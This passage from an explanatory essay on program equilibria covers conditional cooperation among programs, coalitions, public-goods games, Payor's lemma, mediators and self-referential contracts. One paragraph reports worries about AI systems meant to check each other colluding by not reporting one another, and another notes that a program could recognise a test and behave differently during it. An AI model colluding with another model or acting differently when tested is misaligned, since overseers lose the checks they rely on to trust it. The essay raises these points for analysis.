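In some games, programs can sustain cooperation by each simulating just one other player, chosen at random. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives every player 1, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 and gives the others nothing. If everyone cooperates, each gets 3. Suppose player 1 defects with probability *q*, and each of the other two programs cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the player it simulates. Each of them then defects with probability *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because it may simulate player 1 or the other program, which may have copied player 1. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting but loses 1 for each other player who defects, so it can't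 gain on average by defecting if ε is at most ⅓.

This works because defecting punishes everyone, so the programs don't have to know who defected first. Who defected first does matter in the game where player 1 moves money between the others, because taking 3 from the wrong player would reward the one who deviated. If player 1's program simulates player 3 and sees a defection, player 3 may have started it or may be copying player 2.

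### Simulating an imaginary repeated game

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting each program reconstruct a whole history of play. All programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is 0, it plays an opening action without simulating anything.
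3. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, several times. It removes one number from the start of the sequence for one set of simulations, two for another, and so on up to *T*.
4. It arranges the results as the rounds of a repeated game and applies a rule such as "cooperate unless someone has defected, and then punish whoever defected first".

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so *T* is 2. A simulated program that receives the sequence without its first number computes a *T* of 1, and one that receives it without the first two computes a *T* of 0. Each simulated program has a lower *T* than the program that started it, so the process must stop. A simulated program can't determine how many numbers were removed, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

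Each program also has private random numbers. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the other programs receive a special symbol instead of its action, and they can be written to punish this. The programs have to store and reuse results to keep the expected running time finite, as do the simulating programs for private information.

With shared randomness, programs of this kind can sustain any combination of payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minmax payoff. This includes correlated outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover. These programs also ignore harmless differences in wording.

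### What is impossible without shared randomness

If each program has only its own random numbers, the programs may reconstruct different histories and so can't be sure of punishing together. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce a split of 9 each whatever the third pirate does, but a single lawyer is useless against a defector.

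Pirate 1 would lose 1 by defecting if both others always responded with lawyers. But pirate 1's designer can exploit the lack of shared randomness. Each program shortens its own sequence in its simulations, but only up to the first number below ε, so the number just after that one is the same in all of that program's simulations. Pirate 1's program defects if this number is below ¾, so pirate 1 either always defects or never defects within one program's simulations.

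Pirates 2 and 3 each detect a defection with probability ¾, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does, so both hire lawyers only 9 times in 16. Pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average, or about 10.66 if they respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers. Either way, pirate 1 gets more than the 10 from cooperating.

More elaborate simulations don't solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues show that any simulation-based program has a depth (the length of its longest chain of simulations) that depends on its own random numbers. Suppose pirate 1 defects only when its program's depth is at least *t*. The others can detect this only when their own programs' depth is at least *t* + 1.

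Let *t* be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least ¾, and suppose pirate 1 defects at depth *t* or more. If the others responded by defecting, pirate 1 would still average at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5, which wouldn't deter it, so they must use lawyers. Defecting gains pirate 1 at most 4 and the lawyers cost it 1, so pirate 2's program must reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least ¾. If pirate 2 instead defects at depth *t* + 1 or more, the same reasoning shows that pirate 1's program must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least ¾. This contradicts the definition of *t*, so no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness, although copy-matching programs can.

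Simulation does work without shared randomness when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, because it then doesn't matter whether the punishers act at the same time. The game in which player 1 moves money has such payoffs. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting but loses 3 for each punisher who detects it. Each of the two punishers does so with probability at least 1 − ε, so the expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε), and defecting brings no net gain on average if ε is at most ⅙.

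Designers might also create the shared randomness themselves. Each would write a random seed into their program, and the programs would combine the seeds, as in the coin toss for choosing a pub. But a finite seed produces only a limited number of different sequences, so there is a longest possible history. A program that recognised this history could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this too hard to exploit, but leave the question for later work.

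### When two designers deviate together

All these theorems guarantee only that no designer can gain by breaking an agreement alone. In a strong equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, there is also no group of players who could all gain by changing their choices together.

Suppose three players divide a payoff of 12. Each proposes a division, and if at least two propose the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise all get 0. If everyone proposes 4 each, no single player can change the result. But players 1 and 2 can both gain by switching to a division that gives them 6 each and player 3 nothing, so the equal division is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one.

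Even when programs can read each other, two designers can always gain by switching programs together. Any two players can hold the third to 0, so by the folk theorem every division is a program equilibrium, but none of these equilibria is strong. Whatever programs the designers submit, the two players with the lowest average payoffs get at most 8 of the 12 between them. Their designers could switch to programs that always name a division of the whole 12 between those two players, with more for each than before. The third program can read the new programs but has no action that would stop them.

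*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) notes that strong equilibria do not always exist. The same is true of coalition-proof equilibria, which only have to withstand group deviations that are themselves stable against further deviations by members of the group. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) uses a less demanding standard, taken from work by Laraki, in which an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by a specified list of coalitions that can form. This is Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single players, and strong equilibrium if it contains every possible group.

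Sometimes programs do protect against groups that deviate together. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each program cooperates only if all three texts are identical. If two designers deviate, the third program defects, and the pair gets at most 4 in total instead of 6. All three can't gain together either, because full cooperation already gives the highest total. The programs therefore form a strong equilibrium. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) gets a similar result for any number of players who make commitments before the game.

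In other games the programs have to choose their punishment carefully. Suppose player 1 can move money between players 2 and 3. Tennenholtz's program punishes only the deviator with the lower number, so if players 2 and 3 deviate together, player 1 takes 3 from player 2 and gives it to player 3. The pair can exploit this by having player 2 always defect and player 3 defect half the time. Player 2 then gets 6.5 on average, player 3 gets 8.5 and player 1 gets 1.5. If player 1's program could work out the pair's plan, it could take 3 from player 3 instead, leaving player 3 with 2.5 and no reason to join the plan.

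Repeated games offer a more general defence against group deviations. *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, by Ali and Liu, proves a folk theorem that holds even when groups can deviate together, provided that everyone sees what everyone does and the players are patient enough. The coalitions in the paper have limited power to commit, so play in later rounds can turn their members against one another, whereas two designers who replace their programs in a one-shot game are committed for good. For one-shot games, Kalai and colleagues point to work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on strong equilibria with a mediator, a party that plays for those who delegate to it.

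### Agreements at an outsider's expense

A pair of players may also use readable programs to make an agreement they couldn't otherwise keep. Suppose two sellers face the original two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one. A buyer gets 4 if both prices are low, 2 if only one is, and 0 if both are high.

If the sellers can't read each other's programs, both charge the low price. Each seller gets 1 and the third player gets 4. With copy-matching programs, the sellers can sustain high prices, which gives them 2 each and the third player 0. This solves the sellers' Prisoner's Dilemma but lowers the total payoff from 6 to 4. Shops can achieve something similar by advertising that they will match competitors' prices. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that such promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best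 choice.

Duclaux and colleagues worry about this kind of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. Each system may be tempted to report the other, but both may do better by their own standards if neither does, and this mutual cooperation would defeat the purpose of the checks.

An outsider can resist if it has an action that hurts the pair. For example, suppose the buyer also submits a program and can walk away, leaving everyone with 0. If its program buys only when both prices are low, the sellers can get at most 1 each, however they coordinate. The third player in the division game has no such action, and neither does anyone who is affected by the game but isn't playing it.

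### Bargaining in larger groups

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove their results on renegotiation for *n* players and say that having more than two raises no qualitatively new challenges. Each designer treats the other *n* − 1 programs as a single opponent, so the argument that renegotiating leaves a designer no worse off still works. Under similar assumptions, every player still gets at least their Pareto meet minimum, the worst payoff they receive in any efficient outcome. As with two players, repeated renegotiation may achieve hardly more than this.

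In practice the guarantee is likely to be weaker. All *n* programs must renegotiate and accept a common outcome, and if one doesn't, they all fall back on their defaults. If a designer thinks each of nine others has an independent 90% chance of submitting a compatible program, the chance that all nine will is 39%. Each designer must also be certain that none of the others will punish the offer, an assumption that was already questionable with two players.

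The guaranteed payoff can also fall, because adding people can add efficient outcomes that leave someone out. Suppose a third person joins the two who are scheduling a meeting, and a new slot is worth 2.5 to each of the original two but nothing to the newcomer. No other slot gives the original two as much in total, so this one is efficient, and the newcomer's Pareto meet minimum is 0. In the game of dividing 12, the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for everyone.

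Refusing unfair offers at random also prevents more agreements as the number of programs grows. If ten programs each accept a compromise with probability 5/6 and randomise independently, all ten accept only 16% of the time. The programs can again avoid the extra loss by using a shared random draw.

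## Can conditional programs pay for a public good?

A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. If a group has to pay for one, each member is tempted to leave the cost to the others.

Suppose ten players each hold 1 unit and can keep it or contribute it. Each unit contributed gives 0.3 to every player, including the contributor. If *m* players contribute, each contributor gets 0.3*m* and everyone else gets 1 + 0.3*m*.

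| Others who contribute | Payoff from keeping the unit | Payoff from contributing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 3 |

A player who contributes their unit always loses 0.7, because they give up 1 and get back only 0.3. But each contribution is worth 3 to the group. This is a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone keeps their unit and gets 1, although they would each get 3 if they all contributed.

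### All ten or nobody

The copy-matching program extends to this game. All designers submit the same text, which contributes only if all ten texts are identical. Each designer then gets 3. A designer who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other nine programs keep their units, so this is a program equilibrium. Groups can't gain by switching programs together either, since even nine designers would get at most 2.7 each on average.

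Carrying out the threat behind this equilibrium hurts the players who make it. If one player drops out, the other nine could still get 2.7 each by continuing to contribute, but their programs stop contributing and they get 1 each.

An accidental copying error can have the same effect as a free rider. Suppose all ten programs read the texts from one shared copy, and each text has a 0.02 probability of being garbled in copying. The group succeeds only if all ten texts are copied correctly, which has probability 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82%. With a hundred members, the probability falls to 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 13%. The larger group would have to reduce the error rate to 0.2% per text to have an 82% chance of success.

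If each of the ten programs instead makes its own copies of the other nine texts, there are 90 chances for an error, and all ten contribute only 16% of the time. In most other cases, some programs contribute while those that misread a text do not.

The designers also have to choose the same text in the first place, which is harder for ten people than for two.

### A threshold of five

A more forgiving program contributes if at least five of the ten texts match, counting its own, so a few garbled texts don't stop it from contributing. But if all ten designers submit this program, no single program is pivotal, meaning that none determines whether the others contribute. If one designer switches to a program that never contributes, the other nine still meet the threshold, and the free rider gets 3.7 instead of 3.

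After the first designer leaves, the next one also gains 0.7 by leaving, and so on until five are left. Each of those five is pivotal, because the other four would stop contributing if one left. A contributor gets 1.5 and would get 1 by leaving. The five free riders get 2.5 each and would get 1.8 by joining. Nobody gains by switching, but the total payoff has fallen from 30 to 20.

There are 252 ways to choose the five contributors, and every player would rather be one of the five who don't contribute. If the designers can't agree on who must contribute, they may each choose at random between the threshold program and one that never contributes. In the equilibrium where all ten use the same probability, each submits the threshold program about a third of the time. At least five do so in only 22% of cases, and the average payoff is 1.24, barely more than if nobody contributed.

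As in the game of Chicken, a designer could gain by announcing early that they will never contribute. Listing the contributors in the common text would prevent a race to announce first, but the designers would have to bargain over the list.

Changing the threshold doesn't remove the problem. Three contributors would get only 0.9 each, so the smallest group worth joining has four members. With a threshold of nine, nine players get 2.7 each and one gets 3.7, and they have to settle which player gets 3.7.

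### How forgiving a group can be

A player gains nothing by free riding if the others cut back enough in response. If their total contribution falls to *c* units on average, the free rider gets 1 + 0.3*c*. This is no more than 3 as long as *c* is at most 6⅔, so the other nine don't all have to stop contributing.

One solution uses the same idea as Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers. If exactly one text fails to match, the programs use a shared random draw to contribute with a probability just under 74%, so a free rider gets slightly less than 3. With a 2% chance of garbling each text, the group of ten succeeds about 94% of the time instead of 82%.

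More frequent errors would let the group be even more forgiving. Suppose all ten programs use a threshold of nine and copying garbles each text with probability 0.05. A designer who submits the common program gets 2.83 on average, while a free rider gets 2.70. The free rider does worse because one garbled text among the other nine is enough to stop the group. A threshold of nine is stable in this way once the error rate is above about 3.9%.

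### Contributing by proof

Programs can avoid comparing texts by proving things about one another instead. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch describes a rule for groups that relies on a lemma by James Payor. In the ten-player game, each program contributes if it can prove this statement:

*If there is a proof that all ten contribute, then all ten contribute.*

Critch reads the statement as a kind of trustworthiness. A group is trustworthy in this sense if it would cooperate after verifying that it would cooperate. Each program checks that the group is trustworthy before joining.

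Let *x* be the statement "all ten contribute", and as before, let □*x* mean that *x* has a proof and ⊢ *x* that the system proves it. Payor's lemma is

if ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch's follow-up, goes through the proof in words. For the ten programs it runs like this:

1. If *x* is true, then so is "if □*x*, then *x*", because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is always true.
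2. A proof of *x* therefore gives a proof of that weaker statement. In symbols, □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By the programs' own code, if □*x* → *x* has a proof, all ten contribute. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □*x* → *x*.
5. The first four steps are a proof of □*x* → *x*, so that statement has a proof.
6. By step 3, all ten contribute.

The programs don't have to be copies, and they can even use different proof systems, as long as each includes the standard axioms of arithmetic. When the systems differ, □ means that all ten systems have a proof. The argument also works if a program contributes unconditionally, because step 3 remains true.

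The programs also resist free riders, as long as they contribute only when they find the proof. If one designer submits a program that never contributes, *x* is false, so a sound system can't prove it. The system can't prove □*x* → *x* either, because by Löb's theorem it could then prove *x*. So the other nine programs keep their units, and the free rider gets 1.

Under this rule, however, still either everyone contributes or no one does, so one program that is too complicated to analyse can stop the whole group. Redefining *x* as "at least five contribute" would bring back the earlier problem, because nine programs could prove it without the tenth, whose designer could then get 3.7 by not contributing.

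### What the lemma adds to Löb's theorem

A group version of DUPOC contributes if it proves directly that all ten will contribute. Its code makes □*x* → *x* true, and Löb's theorem then gives *x*. But the proof of Löb's theorem uses the self-referential sentence Ψ and requires a system that can prove that its own proofs can be checked. Payor's lemma requires neither, and Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for a proof that uses it, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

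*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) measures the difference another way. It assumes that one of two programs defects, then traces what each would have to imagine about the other until a contradiction appears. Reaching the contradiction takes two levels of imagined situations with Payor's condition and four with the Löbian one.

The shorter proof can still produce the original program. *Is there only one FairBot* shows that for two players with no limit on proof length, Payor's condition is equivalent to the original FairBot's, which is to cooperate exactly when the opponent provably cooperates. The essay on Kripke frames had presented the two as separate programs, but its author later wrote a follow-up entitled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

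Payor had similar doubts. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), he described several related designs, then noticed that their core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem". He later added that he thought they had better foundations, but couldn't yet explain why. In one design, each program checks whether a proof of its own cooperation would lead all the others to cooperate. The argument removes one program from the group at a time until two are left. In another, the group designates a single process to do the checking, and all the programs cooperate if that process provably gives the signal. This simplifies the logic, but Payor warns that the group can be manipulated if the process doesn't check reliably.

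A real program also has to limit the length of the proofs it considers, which creates a new risk. Suppose a program tries to prove "if there is a short proof that all ten contribute, then all ten contribute" while one player is a free rider. No such short proof exists, and if the program's own limit is high enough, it can confirm this by checking every possible short proof. The "if" statement is then true only because its first half is false, which is the same problem DIMCID has, and the program contributes despite the free rider. A reply to Critch's post suggests a two-player program that avoids this by assuming a proof slightly longer than the ones it searches for. The reply states that two such programs cooperate if their limits are high enough, but doesn't give a full proof.

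### Beliefs instead of proofs

People and institutions rarely have proofs about each other, so a version that used probabilities would apply much more widely. But Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski's intuitive explanation is that someone can be confident that their beliefs about a statement are accurate without thinking the statement likely. He adds that Löbian cooperation can depend on small differences between the programs' proof systems, even when everyone is confident that both systems are sound.

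Payor's lemma adapts to probabilities better than Löb's theorem does. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), Demski replaces "has a proof" with "has a probability above *c*". Under this definition, a conclusion can fall below the threshold even when its premises are above it. If *c* is 0.9, and both "*x*" and "if *x* then *y*" have probabilities just above 0.9, it follows only that *y* has a probability above 0.8. The proof of Löb's theorem needs that kind of inference. The proof of Payor's lemma needs only step 2, which moves from a statement to a weaker one, and a weaker statement is never less probable.

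*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) lets each member of the group have its own threshold. Suppose nine programs have a threshold of 0.6 and the tenth has a threshold of 0.95. Each contributes if it assigns a probability above its own threshold to the statement "if the group believes with probability above 0.95 that all ten will contribute, then all ten will". Every program uses the strictest threshold, 0.95, inside the statement, and the lemma implies that all ten contribute.

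It isn't clear that any consistent system supports this argument. Demski left open whether his assumptions are consistent once a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Kumar used a logic that Paul Christiano had proposed in 2012, and assumed that the statements with probability 1 in that logic are exactly the provable ones. Demski replied with a counterexample, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1". Christiano's logic gives it probability 1, although it is neither true nor provable. Kumar has since called the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stands by some of its core intuitions. *Probabilistic Logic <> Oracles* tries to rebuild the result with a different formal tool, but by its own account it is an unpolished draft that is probably wrong in places.

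Unreliable programs raise a further problem. One of Kumar's readers asked what happens if each program contributes only with some probability once its condition is met. With three programs, the argument still gives some chance of full cooperation if each contributes more than two-thirds of the time. In general, if *n* programs each contribute with probability *p*, they all contribute with probability at least

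1 − *n*(1 − *p*).

For ten programs with *p* = 0.98 this is 80%, but it guarantees nothing if *p* is 0.9 or less. A hundred programs would need *p* above 0.99 for any guarantee. Demski pointed out that the lemma now also proves something weaker, that the programs should expect cooperation, which is useful only if their probability estimates are good.

### Conditional contributions among people

Another of these discussions compares Payor's lemma to an assurance contract, in which people promise money to a project if enough others do the same. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets funded.

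Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) tested a scheme of this kind in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*. Each person sends a message of the form "I am willing to contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total". Suppose an organiser then picks the largest group of contributors whose conditions are all met. In the ten-player game, anyone who sends 4 or more runs no risk, because a contributor in a group of at least four gets at least 1.2. Reischmann and Oechssler call risk-free messages unexploitable, and prove that if people send only unexploitable messages and keep switching to ones that serve them better, every stable outcome is Pareto-efficient.

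The game with five contributors and five free riders shows how such revisions can help:

| Messages | Who contributes | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Five say "5", five say "never" | The first five | 1.5 to contributors, 2.5 to the others |
| Five say "5", four say "10", one says "never" | The first five | 1.5 to contributors, 2.5 to the others |
| Five say "5", five say "10" | All ten | 3 to everyone |

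A free rider who changes from "never" to "10" risks nothing, because the condition holds only if everybody contributes. The first four changes have no effect. When the last free rider changes, their payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.

The result is also stable. A player who switches from "10" to "never" gets 2.5, because the first five still contribute, while one who switches from "5" to "never" gets 1, because everyone stops. If a "10" player drops out by accident, the group still has five contributors instead of none. Given the limit of 6⅔ units, the reserve group could have six members, which would leave a free rider with 2.8, but not seven, which would leave a free rider with 3.1.

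Reischmann and Oechssler ran laboratory experiments in which participants either all valued the public good equally and knew it, or had different, private valuations. All the stable outcomes in both conditions were consistent with the theory. People contributed significantly more often than in a comparison game where they simply chose whether to contribute.

These messages resemble very short programs. Each commits its sender to an action that depends on the others, and a cautious sender can cooperate without risking exploitation. But a message refers to the number of contributors, while a copy-matching program refers to the text of the other programs. Someone who says "9" and someone who says "10" can therefore both contribute, although their messages differ.

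The messages also can't contradict one another, as the promises of Kalai and colleagues' two shops to undercut each other did. An additional contributor never causes someone else's condition to fail, so a largest acceptable group always exists. Designers could put the same rule into their programs, with a number for each player, so they wouldn't need an organiser. They would still have to agree on the rule, and in a game played once they couldn't revise their numbers after seeing the result.

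### Climate commitments

Most countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement are unconditional, which gives other countries an opportunity to free ride. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries make their commitments depend on one another's. The proposal follows the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The compact takes effect only when its members have a majority of the electoral votes, so a state that joins early doesn't have to act alone.

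A single threshold works better for the election compact than for a climate agreement, because states that stay out can't change the result once the compact's members control a majority. When enough countries are cutting emissions, though, the others can benefit without cutting their own, like the five free riders in the game. A climate agreement would therefore need conditions that keep rewarding new members after the first threshold, as the messages "5" and "10" do.

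Countries can also vary the size of their cuts. Suppose each of ten countries promises to match the average cut of the other nine, up to 1 unit. Every promise is kept if all ten cut by 1, but also if all cut by 0.4 or by nothing. So the agreement has to specify that the largest cuts consistent with the promises take effect.

Heitzig's *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* studies the equilibria of such schemes and how players might learn to reach them. Oechssler's *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (2026) extends the idea to a broad class of dilemmas in which players can contribute in several ways at once. It shows that if players repeat the game and revise their commitments without exposing themselves to exploitation, contributions converge to a Pareto-efficient level.

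Oechssler's scheme and the one for climate policy both assume that each country's commitment is binding, though neither relies on a central authority to enforce an agreement. A submitted program is automatically binding, but a government that passes a conditional climate law can repeal it after other countries have made their cuts.

Conditional promises may also influence voters less than they influence programs. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger tested in three experiments across ten high-emitting countries whether one government's pledge raises support for ambitious climate policy elsewhere. Only unconditional pledges raised support. The experiments measured public opinion, not the response to a binding mechanism, but a government may need that support before it can adopt a matching commitment.

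### Groups of language models

Language models can read another program without requiring it to match a text or come with a proof, but they make mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Strategies that randomise were harder to predict.

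If a group of ten needed a correct reading of every program, and each reading had an independent 88% chance of being right, the group would succeed only 28% of the time. Newer models should do better than the ones in this 2025 study, and designers can make their programs easier to understand by writing simpler code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran contests between two programs at a time and simulated a population in which successful strategies spread, so they didn't test whether a large group can pay for something together.

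Payments can discourage free riding without stopping the whole project. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* discusses contracts under which language-model agents pay one another depending on what they do. It compares these contracts to an agreement among roommates that whoever fails to clean up must pay for the next cleaner.

In the ten-player game, a contract could require any signer who keeps their unit to pay 0.8 to the others. Keeping the unit would then be worth 0.2 and contributing it 0.3, so each signer would contribute regardless of what the others did. But a player who refuses to sign owes nothing, and would get 3.7 by keeping their unit if the other nine signed and contributed. To prevent this, the contract could take effect only if all ten sign, but then a single refusal or lost signature would again leave everyone with 1.

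## What can an institution do with the programs submitted to it?

Under a contract that binds only when all ten players sign, the players still choose their own actions. They could instead let a mediator act for them. The mediator can't force anyone to delegate, but how it plays for those who do can depend on who has delegated.

### A mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player now has three options:

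| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row never gets less by delegating than by acting alone, and if Column delegates too, Row gets 2 instead of 1 or 0. Row therefore doesn't have to predict Column's choice. The designers also don't have to write the same text, as they would with copy-matching programs, because the mediator publishes one rule and each player only has to accept it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since a player who delegates while the other defects still gets 1.

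*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) defines a mediator as a list of lotteries over actions, one for each group of players that might delegate. Everyone delegating is a mediated equilibrium if each player does best by delegating when all the others do.

In one example, players each choose between two machines for a job. Suppose there are ten players. A job on the slow machine always costs 1.1. A job on the fast machine costs nothing, unless all ten jobs are there, in which case each costs 1. The fast machine has the lower cost for each player whatever the others do, so all ten use it, for a total cost of 10. A mediator can pick one job at random for the slow machine, which lowers each player's average cost to 0.11. If a player withdraws, the mediator sends all the other jobs to the fast machine, and the player who withdrew has a cost of at least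 1.

Davis and colleagues credit the general result to Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), who study games with mediators. In any symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, a mediator can sustain the highest possible total payoff. For a single deviator, the argument is short:

1. The mediator assigns the roles in the best outcome at random, so each player averages an equal share of the highest total.
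2. A finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same mixed strategy and gets the same payoff *w*, which can't exceed that equal share.
3. If one player withdraws, the mediator plays this strategy for all the others. The player who withdrew then gets at most *w*.

Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly study strong mediated equilibria, in which delegation by everyone withstands deviations by groups as well as by single players. They show that mediators can achieve this in several classes of games. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, has no strong equilibrium without a mediator, because two defectors would both gain by cooperating. With a mediator, delegation by both players is strong, because no outcome gives both more than the 2 each gets by delegating.

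A mediator can't provide this protection in every symmetric game. When three players divide 12 units by majority vote, any two can withdraw from the mediator and name a division between themselves. The mediator then controls only the third player's proposal, which can't change the outcome.

When the players differ, a mediator may be unable to deter even a single deviator. In another example from Davis and colleagues, one player has a job of size 1 and the other a job of size 2.41. A job's delay equals the total load on the fast machine, or 3.83 times the load on the slow one. The average delay, weighted by size, is lowest if the small job goes to the slow machine, where it waits 3.83. But its owner can withdraw and use the fast machine, where it waits at most 3.41. The mediator could compensate the owner by sometimes sending the large job to the slow machine, but the delay this adds would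 cancel the saving. The best mediated equilibrium puts both jobs on the fast machine, with an average delay 21% above the minimum.

### The power to punish

The mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma succeeds only because it changes its play when someone withdraws. If it kept cooperating for Column after Row withdrew, Row would get 3 by defecting.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, compare the two extremes. A weak intermediary can't react when a player withdraws, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it can sustain only mutual defection. A strong one can direct all the other players against the one who withdrew, even if this hurts those other players. It can therefore sustain any lottery over outcomes that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves against hostile opponents.

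This power worries regulators when the intermediary is a cartel or a pricing platform, so Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg ask when even a strong intermediary can't change the outcome. They find that this happens exactly when some combination of actions meets two conditions. Each player can guarantee their payoff from it by playing their own part, and, under some rescaling of each player's payoffs, every other combination has a lower total payoff.

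In the two sellers' Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating means charging a high price. If a regulator fines each seller 1.1 for doing so, the sellers get 1.8 in total (0.9 each) when both charge a high price, 1.9 when only one does, and 2 when neither does. Each seller can guarantee 1 by charging a low price. Any plan that sometimes includes a high price has an average total below 2, so at least one seller gets less than 1 on average and withdraws.

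A mediator is stronger if it can see what the other players do before it acts. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), each player submits an action and a choice of whether to delegate, and the mediator can react to the actions of those who don't delegate. In the earlier game where players 1 and 2 punish player 3 with a hidden coin, player 3 loses ½ on average. A mediator that acts for both punishers and sees player 3's action first can make player 3 lose 1 every time.

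### What source code adds to a report

Most mechanisms that economists study receive reports, such as bids or claimed valuations. An institution that receives a program gets a rule for how to act in every situation the program might face, and it can use the program in at least four ways.

An institution can run a submitted program on hypothetical inputs to learn how it would behave in situations that never arise. The program's designer might misreport this behaviour. The proposed repair to conditional renegotiation needs this information because it withholds the fallback from programs that demand more when they expect to receive the fallback. But tests cover only the inputs that the institution tries, and a program that can recognise a test can behave differently during it.

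A designer who submits a program also reveals private information to the institution. Suppose a buyer's program accepts any whole-number price up to a limit between 1 and 128. The institution can find the limit in seven runs by halving the range each time. If the institution shares the limit with the seller, the buyer will pay the full amount.

An institution can also check a promise about a program by asking for a proof. The programs of Critch and colleagues rely on a checker that takes source code, a claim and a proposed proof, and determines whether the proof is valid. Proof languages such as HOL and Coq already include checkers of this kind. Checking a proof is much easier than searching for one, so the institution can leave the search to the designer. If the proof system is sound, a valid proof guarantees that the promise holds for every input the claim covers, including untested ones.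 This requirement disadvantages designers whose programs behave well but have no proof short enough to submit.

Third, the institution can supply shared randomness. If it draws the random numbers after the designers have submitted their programs, no designer can write a program that exploits those numbers. It can also show the numbers to the programs that kept an agreement and hide them from one that didn't, which makes the punishment of player 3 possible without a mediator. However, the designers must trust the institution not to redraw until it likes the result. They could avoid having to trust it if each of them also contributed a number, as in the coin toss for choosing a pub, provided that everyone, including the institution, commits to a number before seeing the others'.

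Finally, the institution decides what information each program receives. It can keep a player's type hidden until the conditions for disclosing it are met. It can also give programs labels. Two identical programs that must take different jobs will always choose the same one if they receive the same input. With the labels "player 1" and "player 2" and a shared coin, they can take different jobs every time. However, the programs then depend on the institution for information about each other, and the institution may see everything.

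### Contracts that refer to contracts

An institution has to know what the contracts it receives require before it can carry them out. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) gives the example of two firms that each promise to charge a high price if the other does and a low price otherwise. Both promises are kept if both firms charge high prices or if both charge low prices, so a court would have to choose between these outcomes.

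Real laws have the same difficulty. Pennsylvania exempts workers from its income tax if they live in a state with a "reciprocal" agreement. If the other state exempted Pennsylvania's residents unconditionally, the arrangement wouldn't be stable, because Pennsylvania would have no reason to grant its own exemption. So the other state must make its exemption conditional on Pennsylvania's, which is itself conditional on the other state's, and so on forever.

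Other researchers escape the regress by restricting which contracts the players may write, as Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, point out. Peters and Szentes instead allow every contract that the players can define in the language of arithmetic. They give each text a number, its Gödel code, and let each contract be a function of the other contracts' codes. A reciprocal contract then needs no special vocabulary:

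1. Write a template with a blank *x*: "Take the text whose code is *x* and write *x* in its blank. If the other contract's code is the code of the resulting text, cooperate. Otherwise defect."
2. The template is itself a text, so it has a code. Call it *g*.
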